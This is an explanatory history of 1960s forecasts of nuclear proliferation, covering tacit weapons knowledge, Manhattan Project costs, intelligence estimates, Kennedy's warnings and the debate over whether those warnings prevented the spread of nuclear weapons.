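# Failed predictions of rapid nuclear proliferation and the role of tacit weapons knowledge

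## What does it take to build a nuclear weapon, and what is tacit knowledge?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that did not have them. In the early 1960s officials and experts expected it to happen quickly, and some warned that twenty or more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Some explanations for the gap concern demand (whether a country wants the bomb), and others concern supply (whether it can get the materials, equipment and skills). One supply-side explanation is that part of the skill is tacit, meaning that nobody has fully written it down and perhaps nobody could. People now cite this history in arguments about frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable at a given time. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model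 on suitable computers.

### The three tasks of a weapons programme

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) divides the work into three tasks: producing fissile material, making it into a weapon, and coupling the weapon to a delivery system, such as an aircraft or a missile. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Weapons come in two basic types, gun and implosion, and the United States had built both by August 1945.

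The material is the expensive part of a first bomb, mostly for physical reasons, although popular histories focus on the weapon's design. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which is unsuitable for a bomb. The useful isotope, uranium-235, is chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by a very slight difference in mass, usually by repeating the same process many times. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from fuel that has become dangerously radioactive.

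The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, spent far more on producing enriched uranium and plutonium than on designing the bombs. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the $1.89 billion it had cost by the end of 1945, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same figures for each site. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63 percent, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where physicists designed the bombs, took 4 percent. A single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. Some of the spending was due to going first, since the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three enrichment technologies running in parallel at Oak Ridge, and a later programme could pick one.

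Employment was just as lopsided. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) gives a peak of 125,310 people in mid-1944, based on a once-secret personnel report. At most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos. Turnover was high (about a fifth of the construction workforce at Hanford every month), so probably around half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have existed without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

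Accounts of the Manhattan Project tend to exaggerate its electricity use. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, wrote in his autobiography that Oak Ridge had consumed one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States, and a government history repeated the claim. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the records and put the figure at about 0.9 percent in August 1945, the peak month of the war. Nichols may have been thinking of Oak Ridge's share of power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier. Even 0.9 percent is a lot for one site, and consumption later rose. According to Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over weapons production, was using 6.7 percent of American electricity by 1957, after two vast new enrichment plants had come on line.

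All this describes the route to a first bomb, which the Americans could drop from a bomber they were building anyway. Wellerstein points out that over the whole Cold War, delivery systems took most of the money.

### Who has the bomb, and who could have it

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The test dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Country | First nuclear test |
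|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 29 August 1949 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 |
| France | 13 February 1960 |
| China | 16 October 1964 |
| Israel | No confirmed test; presumed first weapon in 1967 |
| India | 18 May 1974 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 |

The Israeli date is uncertain. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, writes that Israel secretly built its first bomb in 1967. Independent experts have strong evidence that Israel probably tested a device in 1979, though no government has officially confirmed it. South Africa, which built six weapons and later dismantled them, would be the tenth country. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of which belonged to the United States and Russia.

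Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. These countries also accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency and can expect cooperation on civilian nuclear technology. Members that had already tested weapons promise not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and members can leave. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian legislators were debating in November 2026 whether to do so.

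The treaty does not forbid enriching uranium, or extracting plutonium from used fuel, for peaceful purposes, so a country can do most of the expensive work of a weapons programme without breaking its promise. Specialists call this nuclear latency, the ability to make fissile material, and so to build a weapon fairly soon, without having built one. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some latency as a hedge. Latency ranges from that of a state that has practised most of the steps to that of one with an enrichment plant and some good engineers.

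### Explicit and tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a latent country needs, besides the will, to build a nuclear weapon. The requirements include fissile material, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. They also include the knowledge people gain by developing and building a bomb, which analysts seldom discuss.

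Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can put into words, symbols or files, so that others can copy it without ever meeting the person it came from. A blueprint is explicit, and so is a table of measurements. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and that perhaps nobody can, so that people learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. (Carrigan takes this pair of definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who applied them to nuclear weapons.)

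The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, and began as part of a political argument. Polanyi feared that states, above all Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, were destroying the freedom of science, and was alarmed that scientists in Britain were also calling for the government to plan research. He argued that research depends on personal knowledge that no ministry can possess, so only people who have done research can manage it. He summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Historians and sociologists have found this observation useful whatever they think of his politics.

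### Seven laboratories and a laser

The clearest example of tacit knowledge in practice involves a laser rather than a bomb. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which groups around the world had been trying to achieve. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traced how the skill of building this "transversely excited atmospheric" (TEA) laser reached Britain. Several of the lasers would fit in one room, the parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique.

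The British scientists had a growing literature to read, including preprints and internal reports. Several people had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. The literature was still useful for learning what others had achieved and who had done it. Most of the scientists first heard of the laser's success from a short note in *New Scientist*, at a time when some experts had been sure that the principle could not work.

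The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Their scientists visited, telephoned, or went to work there for a time. Four of the twelve links that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer period. Even then, the first attempt often failed and they had to ask again, because the laboratories that helped them did not fully understand their own lasers. A Canadian scientist recognised only because of previous experience that another group's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this too difficult. Another shaped the electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American laboratory used lengths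 of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both failed, which suggests that knowing the facts about the laser was not enough to teach someone else to build it.

It is harder to say how far this generalises. Seven laboratories is a small set, and Collins concedes that he picked a field unusually suited to his argument, since it was new and experimental. He also doesn't claim that a document could never be enough. By the time he wrote, one article had appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build from it, though it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Two European laboratories had also been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, apparently through their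 own work. Lack of know-how delayed these groups by amounts that nobody could have predicted, and a capable group could sometimes succeed without learning from another that already had the know-how.

### Secret, unwritten and unwritable

Reticence was part of what held back the British laboratories. They were competing with one another, and although nobody reported an outright refusal of a visit, hosts answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Knowledge withheld in this way is secret. Its owner could write it down, so a single spy, or a change of mind by the owner, can release all of it at once.

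Nobody had realised that the transformer mattered, so nobody was hiding it, and once somebody did realise, a sentence in a paper could explain the point. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguishes several ways a skill can go unwritten without anyone intending to conceal it. Two experimenters may attend to different details, so that one does not know what to ask and the other does not know what to mention. A visitor may learn from a demonstration what no diagram conveys. People also pick up habits from each other without either person noticing that the habits matter, though researchers come to recognise and explain much of this as a field matures.

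Other knowledge may be impossible to write down. People produce well-formed sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and Collins thinks some of experimental practice is like that. Philosophers disagree about whether any knowledge will always be impossible to write down. Reductionists expect the physics and chemistry of the brain to explain every such ability one day, while others hold that language is a social accomplishment that no account of the brain will explain. Collins leaves the dispute open, which is reasonable because it makes little difference to someone learning to do experiments. As long as a science is developing, it will involve some skills that nobody can yet explain, so newcomers will need a teacher whichever side is right.

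Whether tacit knowledge can be written down matters more over decades. If it can, a patient insider can put it in a manual, and an outsider can often recover it by trial and error. Knowledge that can't be written down spreads only through the people who have it, and is lost if they all die or retire without training anyone.

These are hard to tell apart in a real case. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, kept ringing far longer than anyone in the West could measure. A Glasgow group matched the result only in the summer of 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian colleague. The delay looks like a result of tacit knowledge, but Western scientists had also wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, perhaps from military work, and the Russians had done nothing to clear this up.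 Collins attributes "at least some" of the delay to tacit knowledge, and the share would be hard to quantify.

What counts as tacit also changes. Contact between scientists reveals what was not obvious before, research turns unnoticed habits into stated rules, and a skill that nobody can explain may still spread until most people in a field have it. Engineers can also build the skill into a machine. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine to do it, and staff need training only on that machine. Sociologists use the term "black box" for a purchasable machine or program that does what once took specialised skill.

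## What did the forecasts of the 1960s say, and what happened?

In May 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had nuclear weapons. That month State Department analysts wrote what one of their colleagues called the first systematic intelligence study of which country might be the fourth. Burr reports in *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence* that they thought France, Sweden and West Germany were likely to build the bomb within ten years, and that they expected China to start trying in the same period. France tested a weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. Sweden and West Germany never built one.

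A few weeks later the CIA issued the first National Intelligence Estimate on the subject, which gave the agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) follows the series through its first ten years. In 1957 the agencies were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would acquire nuclear weapons over the next decade. They gave Japan an even chance of doing so and did not know that France had already made the basic decisions to do so. Officials called this the "fourth country" problem. After the French test it became the "Nth country" problem, because nobody knew how many more would follow.

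### Counting the countries that could

In a televised presidential debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, including China (reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). China tested a bomb in October 1964, but it was only the fifth country to do so.

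Kennedy's word "capacity" is vague. If he meant the ability to build a bomb, his figure was close to what some specialists believed. A 1960 study by the National Planning Association, a private American research group, used measures of technology and industry to identify countries that could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, lists the twelve: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. Adding the three original nuclear powers makes fifteen. The study judged that eight more countries had the money but too few technical people, and that another six had enough technical people but lacked the money.

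That makes 26 countries, and Israel is not one of them, although it was the next to build a bomb after China. Israel had French help and a strong motive, and an index of industrial capacity measures neither. The index mattered more because many pessimists assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in March 1960 that no country had so far "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. Canada was already a possible exception.

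In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962), the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated when each of ten countries would be able to build a bomb, and separately described the mood in each. By their reckoning, Canada had been able to since 1957 but was hostile to the idea. India and China would be able to between 1963 and 1965, West Germany in 1965, Italy and Japan in 1966, Sweden in 1969, Switzerland in 1970, Australia in 1971, and Israel some time between 1968 and 1971. They judged the mood to be "nuclear" only in China and West Germany. They thought the right incentives could deter the rest, and pointed to Canada, India, Israel and Sweden as countries that had chosen to abstain and would probably continue to. They were right about Canada and Sweden, but Israel and India went on to build the bomb.

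The intelligence agencies had also become more cautious by then. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) records that in September 1961 they believed no non-communist country had decided to start a weapons programme, apart from those already pursuing one. They named Sweden and India among the countries that might still decide to start one in time to have usable weapons before 1971.

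### McNamara's memorandum and Kennedy's warning

On 12 February 1963, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent President Kennedy a secret memorandum on how a nuclear test ban would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) summarises the memorandum and reproduces its table. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others could follow because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was. The table gives estimates of how long each of nineteen countries, including France, would need for a first test, for a bomb that an aircraft could carry and for a missile. It also rates how much each country wanted the bomb.

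Lavoy names the eight as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and other writers have repeated the list. The list does not match the table well. South Africa is not in the table, and Australia's time to a first test is listed as "unclear" and its motivation as "low". Excluding France, exactly eight countries in the table have a definite time of less than ten years, but they include Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

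Five weeks later, on 21 March, a reporter asked Kennedy whether there was still any hope of a test ban, since the talks in Geneva had stalled. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970, unless the talks succeeded, there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20". He added that some president in the 1970s might have to deal with "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

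Kennedy's figures were totals, since he spoke of ten nuclear states "instead of 4", and the four were the countries that already had the bomb in 1963 (the original three and France). He was therefore warning of 11 to 21 new nuclear states some time in the 1970s, which is still a very large number. Some writers have read the figures as additions. Yusuf, for example, has Kennedy predicting 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, which makes the forecast look worse than it was.

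Kennedy's forecast was also conditional on the test-ban talks failing, and he made it while arguing for a treaty that would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. He added that a country might test ten or fifteen times and end up with a weapon two or three times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Negotiators agreed a partial ban that July, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the talks at least partly succeeded.

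Lavoy says that Kennedy based the forecast on McNamara's memorandum, but the memorandum can only partly explain it. Its figure of eight new countries by 1973 would have made twelve in all, fewer than Kennedy's 15 or 20 by 1975. Kennedy had also used almost the same numbers in the 1960 debate, with a deadline about ten years before 1975. The memorandum may have strengthened a belief that he already held.

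### The secret estimate of June 1963

Three months after the press conference, the intelligence agencies finished a new estimate, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), which specialists usually call NIE 4-63. The CIA has released it in stages. Lavoy worked from a version with the countries' names blacked out. By 2005 the agency had released the estimate's discussion of every main candidate except Israel, and Burr's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities* (2012) included a version with some of the passages on Israel restored. In March 2026 the CIA sent a fuller text to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents. It includes all eight countries' names and a table of times, but a few lines about Israel are still missing.

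The agencies believed that eight countries besides France had the resources to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within ten years. The same eight have definite dates in McNamara's table, and the times to a first test also match, so both documents probably drew on the same technical assessments. The agencies' list differs from the list of eight attributed to McNamara, though Lavoy had presumed they were the same. It includes Canada and Italy but not Australia and South Africa. The source of the list attributed to McNamara is therefore unclear.

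The table below compares the forecasts with what happened. The forecast times start from a decision to go ahead, and the agencies meant them to apply only to decisions made within about a year of the forecast.

| Country | Time from decision to first test | Motivation, according to McNamara | Intentions, according to the agencies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Very low | Unlikely to proceed | Built no weapon |
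| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | Would probably try, unless outside pressure deterred it | Presumed first weapon in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | Uncertain | Built no weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | No sign of plans | Built no weapon |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depended on China | Unlikely under Nehru, but keeping the option open | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | Highly unlikely | Built no weapon |
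| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depended on China | Unlikely within ten years | Built no weapon |
| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | High | Already had a programme | Tested in October 1964 |

According to the agencies, only China had started. They did not think money would stop the others. A country with a good technological base could reach its first explosion for $140–180 million and then make one or two small weapons a year at an annual cost of $20–30 million. A programme producing 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test. Advanced delivery systems could raise the cost much further, and France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it connected with weapons. Uranium had become easier to buy, and countries without the bomb had more than a hundred reactors running or under construction, most of them small research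 reactors.

The agencies concluded that "political determination and strategic objectives" would probably matter more than "national wealth and technical skill". They wrote that, apart from China and Israel, only time and self-imposed restraints kept these countries from some kind of nuclear capability. They expected the restraints to hold and predicted that there would not be "widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years".

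The agencies qualified their forecast by warning that more and more countries would take their civilian programmes "right up to the threshold", so the number of nuclear states could rise quickly if the restraints failed. The first part of this warning has come true, since about two dozen countries now keep some nuclear latency. The agencies also allowed that a country unable to build a bomb itself might buy the skills, or even a finished weapon. Their example was Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic, which was strongly motivated but lacked most of what a programme needs.

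The estimated times can't really be checked for the five countries in the table that never built a weapon, but Israel's case allows a rough comparison. Burr, citing the historian Avner Cohen, writes that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion took the basic decisions in 1962 and that Israel began to build its arsenal in 1967, about five years later. The agencies had estimated two or three years for a test device and about one more for a bomb that an aircraft could carry, so their estimate was somewhat too short even for a determined country with foreign help.

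Forecasters were right about when China would test a bomb but wrong about its fissile material. They thought a test was possible in early 1964 but more likely late that year or afterwards, and they expected the bomb to use plutonium from a small reactor seen in aerial photographs. Yusuf notes that the bomb China tested in October 1964 used highly enriched uranium, which surprised American intelligence.

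### After the Chinese test

The agencies finished another estimate five days after China's test. Burr finds it worse than its predecessor on Israel, because the analysts now thought that Israeli leaders had "probably" not decided to develop nuclear weapons, two years after Ben-Gurion had made the basic decisions. They also expected India to act sooner than it did. In 1963 they had doubted that a Chinese test alone would lead India to build a bomb, but now they put the chance of an Indian decision within a few years at better than even. India did not test for almost ten years, and then called the explosion peaceful. The analysts were right to lower the odds for Sweden to less than even, and they repeated that there would be no widespread proliferation in the next decade.

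The January 1966 estimate has proved the most accurate. The agencies regarded India and Israel as the only serious contenders, and India as the one country likely to start a programme in the next several years. They named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the countries most likely to want the bomb over the following decade, and thought all three would need substantial outside help to get it. Lavoy points out that they underestimated South Africa, which built its weapons largely by itself.

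Beaton, by contrast, grew more pessimistic. After fairly hopeful predictions four years earlier, *Must the Bomb Spread?* (1966), written after the Chinese test, described a path to 32 potential nuclear states by 1995, though arms control agreements might prevent it. Eight countries could join between 1975 and 1985: Canada, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. Another sixteen could follow by 1995, including Greece, Turkey, Mexico, Indonesia and Finland. Those 24 and the five existing nuclear powers make 29, so the total of 32 presumably includes three countries that Beaton expected to join before 1975, perhaps India, Israel and Japan.

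### The score

The next table shows how many of the countries on each list built a nuclear weapon. It uses the date of each country's first test, except for Israel and South Africa, which built weapons without a confirmed test.

| Forecast | What it claimed | Built one by the deadline | Ever built one |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department analysts, 1957 | Likely within ten years | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
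| National Planning Association, 1960 | Able within five years | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | Able by 1971 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| McNamara, February 1963 (the eight that Lavoy names) | Might acquire by 1973 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Intelligence estimate, June 1963 | Able within ten years | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Intelligence estimate, January 1966 | Serious contenders, or most likely to want it within ten years | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
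| Beaton, 1966 | Potential nuclear states by 1995 | 1 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

These rates are not strictly comparable. A forecaster who listed Canada as able to build a bomb was almost certainly correct, and the low score shows only that the ability to build a bomb did not reliably predict whether a country would build one. The lists also missed North Korea entirely, and only the two made in 1966 included Pakistan. Yusuf's claim that every country that built the bomb had been on a list of suspects is true only if one includes lists from later decades.

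McNamara's table has separate ratings for ability and motivation, which allows a better test of what mattered. Apart from France, which already had the bomb, McNamara rated four countries' motivation as moderate or higher: China, Israel, Egypt and West Germany. China and Israel built nuclear weapons. Of the other fourteen countries, whose motivation he rated as low, very low or unclear, only India did, and he had added that India's motivation would depend on China. Ranking the countries by how soon they could test would have put Canada second, just behind China. The numbers are small, and an official with a different sense of Egyptian or German politics might have predicted better or worse, but the ratings of motivation were clearly more useful than the ratings of ability.

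### The public figure and the secret one

Kennedy had feared that there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, if India's test the previous year is enough to count it. His figures implied six new nuclear states by 1970 and at least eleven by 1975, but there were two new ones by 1970 and three by 1975.

In June 1963 the agencies made a judgement on each country but gave no total. Their judgements imply six nuclear states: the four that already had the bomb, China, which was building it, and Israel, which probably would. In June 1973 there were six, and India's test came eleven months later. The forecast was not very precise, since the agencies were openly unsure about Sweden, but they had the right two countries and a good idea of why most of the others would hold back.

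Secret forecasts were not consistently better than public ones. McNamara's memorandum was secret, and so were the estimates that gave Japan an even chance and described Israel as undecided. Beaton and Maddox had only published information and did about as well as the agencies. The better forecasters all asked whether each country wanted the bomb. Even the number of countries that *could* build one depended on how strictly officials counted. The State Department's *Draft Position Paper*, written in 1964 shortly before the Chinese test, gave the number as "at least three or four" besides the existing nuclear powers, if a government had to be sure of success before deciding to build one.

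Kennedy gave his number publicly at a press conference, but the more accurate estimate stayed secret for decades. When Lavoy wrote about it in 2004, the CIA was still withholding the names of the eight countries.

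## Were the forecasts mistaken, or did the warnings help to prevent what they predicted?

Kennedy may have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb, or he may have been right about where the world was heading until governments acted on warnings like his. If the warnings worked, the small number of nuclear states today is a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

### Ability without intention

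Yusuf, who surveyed some sixty years of forecasts, mostly blames the forecasters. They consistently expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did, and independent experts overestimated the pace by more than intelligence agencies. He argues that the early errors came partly from treating technology as the driving force and neglecting intent. He cites Healey's 1960 remark that no country able to build the bomb had resisted the temptation. Only four countries had the bomb then, and all four had acquired the ability because they wanted the weapon, so their record offered little guidance about countries that would gain much of the same ability through civilian reactors.

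Forecasters who focused on technology could also underestimate a poorer but determined country. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, American analysts circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for that test.

Yusuf's diagnosis fits Healey better than it fits the intelligence agencies. In 1957 the agencies thought Canada could build a bomb but was less inclined to than France or Sweden. In 1960 they named seven countries, including Italy, Norway and Australia, that might become able to build a bomb but showed no interest. They also expected European countries to hold back as long as American promises to defend them stayed credible. So even a fairly accurate forecast depended on the United States maintaining those promises.

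A country's chance of having the bomb by a given date is the chance that it decides to build one in time, multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds in time. Measures of industry and engineering mainly help estimate the chance of success. Suppose eight countries are certain to succeed within ten years if they start now, but each has only a one-in-four chance of starting. A list of capable countries would include all eight, but the expected number of new nuclear states is two.

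McNamara estimated in 1963 that Sweden could carry out a first test two to three years after deciding to build a bomb. Sweden never made that decision, so the estimate can't be checked against what happened. Countries that did decide to build one can't be used to test the estimate either, because they probably wanted the bomb more and may have spent more on it. The estimate was still useful for planning. State Department officials pointed out in 1964 that the time a country needed to reach a test was "not a true measure of the time available to us". A government might be hard to dissuade once it had decided, so the United States had to act before then.

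### Kennedy's condition

Kennedy's 1963 warning applied only if the test-ban talks failed, a condition that later writers often leave out. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces the condition with an ellipsis, though he explains that Kennedy was arguing for a test ban. Todd Robinson's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?*, in The National Interest, omits it altogether. By contrast, *Kennedy Gloomy On Test Ban*, an NZPA-Reuter news report from May 1963, included the condition when repeating his figure of ten nuclear powers by 1970.

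Kennedy's forecast of ten nuclear powers was conditional on the test-ban talks failing, but that condition does not make it a good forecast. The negotiators had been trying to ban all nuclear tests, and the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal. The National Security Archive describes the limited ban as a sign of a deeper failure, since supporters of a comprehensive ban had thought that banning all tests was important for curbing proliferation. If Kennedy meant a comprehensive ban, the talks failed and the ten nuclear powers still did not appear.

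Even if a partial test ban counts as a success, it may not have held any country back. McNamara told the Senate that it would do so because testing underground was more expensive, more difficult and slower, but two intelligence assessments quoted by Lavoy make this doubtful. In July 1963 the CIA expected the treaty to be a political and psychological deterrent, except to China, France and Israel, the countries that wanted the bomb most. In April 1964 a joint committee of the intelligence agencies judged that the cost of underground testing was unlikely to deter a country from developing nuclear weapons. India joined the treaty and in 1974 tested underground, as the treaty allowed.

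The Kennedy administration also promoted a multilateral force, in which NATO allies would share control of nuclear weapons, partly to make West Germany less interested in having its own. West Germany never built a bomb, but the allies never created the force, so this remedy at least cannot explain the outcome.

### The Gilpatric committee

The stronger case for the warnings begins with China's nuclear test in October 1964. The next month President Lyndon Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its members disagreed at first but signed a unanimous report, which they presented to Johnson on 21 January 1965. They believed that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". They expected Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to follow if India or Japan decided to build the bomb, and thought it unrealistic to hope that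 Germany and other European countries would then abstain. Without energetic action, they warned, the number of weapons programmes would increase at an accelerating rate, "possibly beginning within a matter of months".

The committee recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a comprehensive test ban, and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa. It also proposed separate approaches to the countries most likely to build the bomb. It said the United States should be ready to offer India protection against nuclear attack in return for a promise not to build the bomb, and should help India gain prestige through other kinds of science. It wanted Israel to be told that American assurances against being overrun by Egypt would end if Israel acquired nuclear weapons. It also called for economic penalties to be prepared that were strong enough to reverse a decision to build the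 bomb.

The report was not immediately popular. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned Johnson that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, and said there would be no public discussion of them for the time being. Time's 1965 essay *Nuclear Proliferation* reported that the conclusions remained secret because of how close cooperation with the Soviet Union might affect the Western alliance.

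Others shared Rusk's doubts, because American officials had never agreed that all proliferation was bad. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015) gives several examples. In September 1961 a State Department memorandum recommended helping India to test a nuclear device, so that a friendly Asian country would test one before China did. In 1963 Kennedy wanted to avoid any treaty clause that would stop him from giving nuclear weapons to France. During the debate over the committee's work, Under Secretary of State George Ball suggested a pool of nuclear weapons that India or Japan could draw on. McNamara opposed such schemes, arguing that "selective proliferation" would be impossible to control.

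McNamara's side won. Johnson ordered work on a nonproliferation programme in June 1965, the Americans and Soviets had agreed on a treaty by late 1966, and it opened for signature in 1968. The historian Francis Gavin credits the committee with helping to transform American policy and preparing the way for the treaty. This matters for judging the warnings because officials who were less afraid of a chain reaction might have helped some friendly countries to get the bomb, rather than just doing nothing.

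Fear of a chain reaction is one of several explanations for the treaty. Other scholars think that the superpowers wanted to keep their allies dependent, or that they designed a universal treaty mainly to stop India and West Germany. Miller replies that officials had worried about independent allies all along, so this worry cannot explain why policy changed when it did. He concedes that it can be hard to tell whether fear of a chain reaction shaped officials' preferences or they used the argument to promote policies they already preferred. Yusuf found no sign that anyone had altered intelligence estimates to suit government policy, but people in policy debates may still have used the estimates selectively.

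### Telling the explanations apart

It seems fairly clear that the warnings changed American policy, but it is harder to establish whether the new policy changed what other countries did. Lavoy writes that proliferation slowed considerably because Johnson made the problem a priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts five nuclear states in roughly the first twenty years and only five more in the next forty. But some slowing was likely anyway, since the countries with the strongest motives and the most resources tend to build weapons first.

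The best evidence would come from the records of each country that did not build the bomb. The warnings did not prevent anything in a country whose government had decided against the bomb before any American pressure, guarantee or treaty. They probably prevented a bomb where a government was close to building one and changed course after a threat or a promise.

Timing gives a rougher test. The committee warned of a rush that might begin within months, but none came in the more than three years before the treaty opened for signature. Private promises and threats could have worked faster than a treaty, but the absence of a rush over those years suggests that the committee was too alarmed. The committee was also wrong to expect Israel to wait for India or Japan, since Israel's nuclear programme dated from the 1950s. However, Pakistan did eventually follow India.

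In their estimate of June 1963, before the Chinese test, the committee or the treaty, the intelligence agencies predicted that there would be no widespread proliferation. They were roughly right, as one would expect if most countries already had their own reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Later policy may still have kept the prediction from failing, since the agencies themselves became more worried about India within days of the Chinese test.

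In an earlier article on the aftermath of China's test, Miller argued that scholars had gone too far in rejecting the idea of nuclear dominoes. He found more reactions to the test than they had recognised. Only India went on to acquire an arsenal in response, and he attributes this "to a significant extent" to American efforts to stop the others. Other causes may also have contributed, and the evidence probably does not support a stronger claim than his.

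### Later forecasts

India's 1974 nuclear test renewed pessimism about proliferation. In December 1975 the CIA named ten more countries that had the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Its analysts thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa have built nuclear weapons.

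With two out of ten correct, the CIA's list was about as inaccurate as those of the early 1960s. But the National Interest counts South Korea, Brazil, Libya and Iran among the countries that pursued nuclear weapons at some point. The CIA had identified interested countries fairly well but was poor at predicting which would succeed. Yusuf's explanation for the early errors, that analysts mistook ability for intention, therefore does not cover this one. Something stopped these countries after they became interested, and Miller thinks it was often the threat of American sanctions, which became credible in the 1970s.

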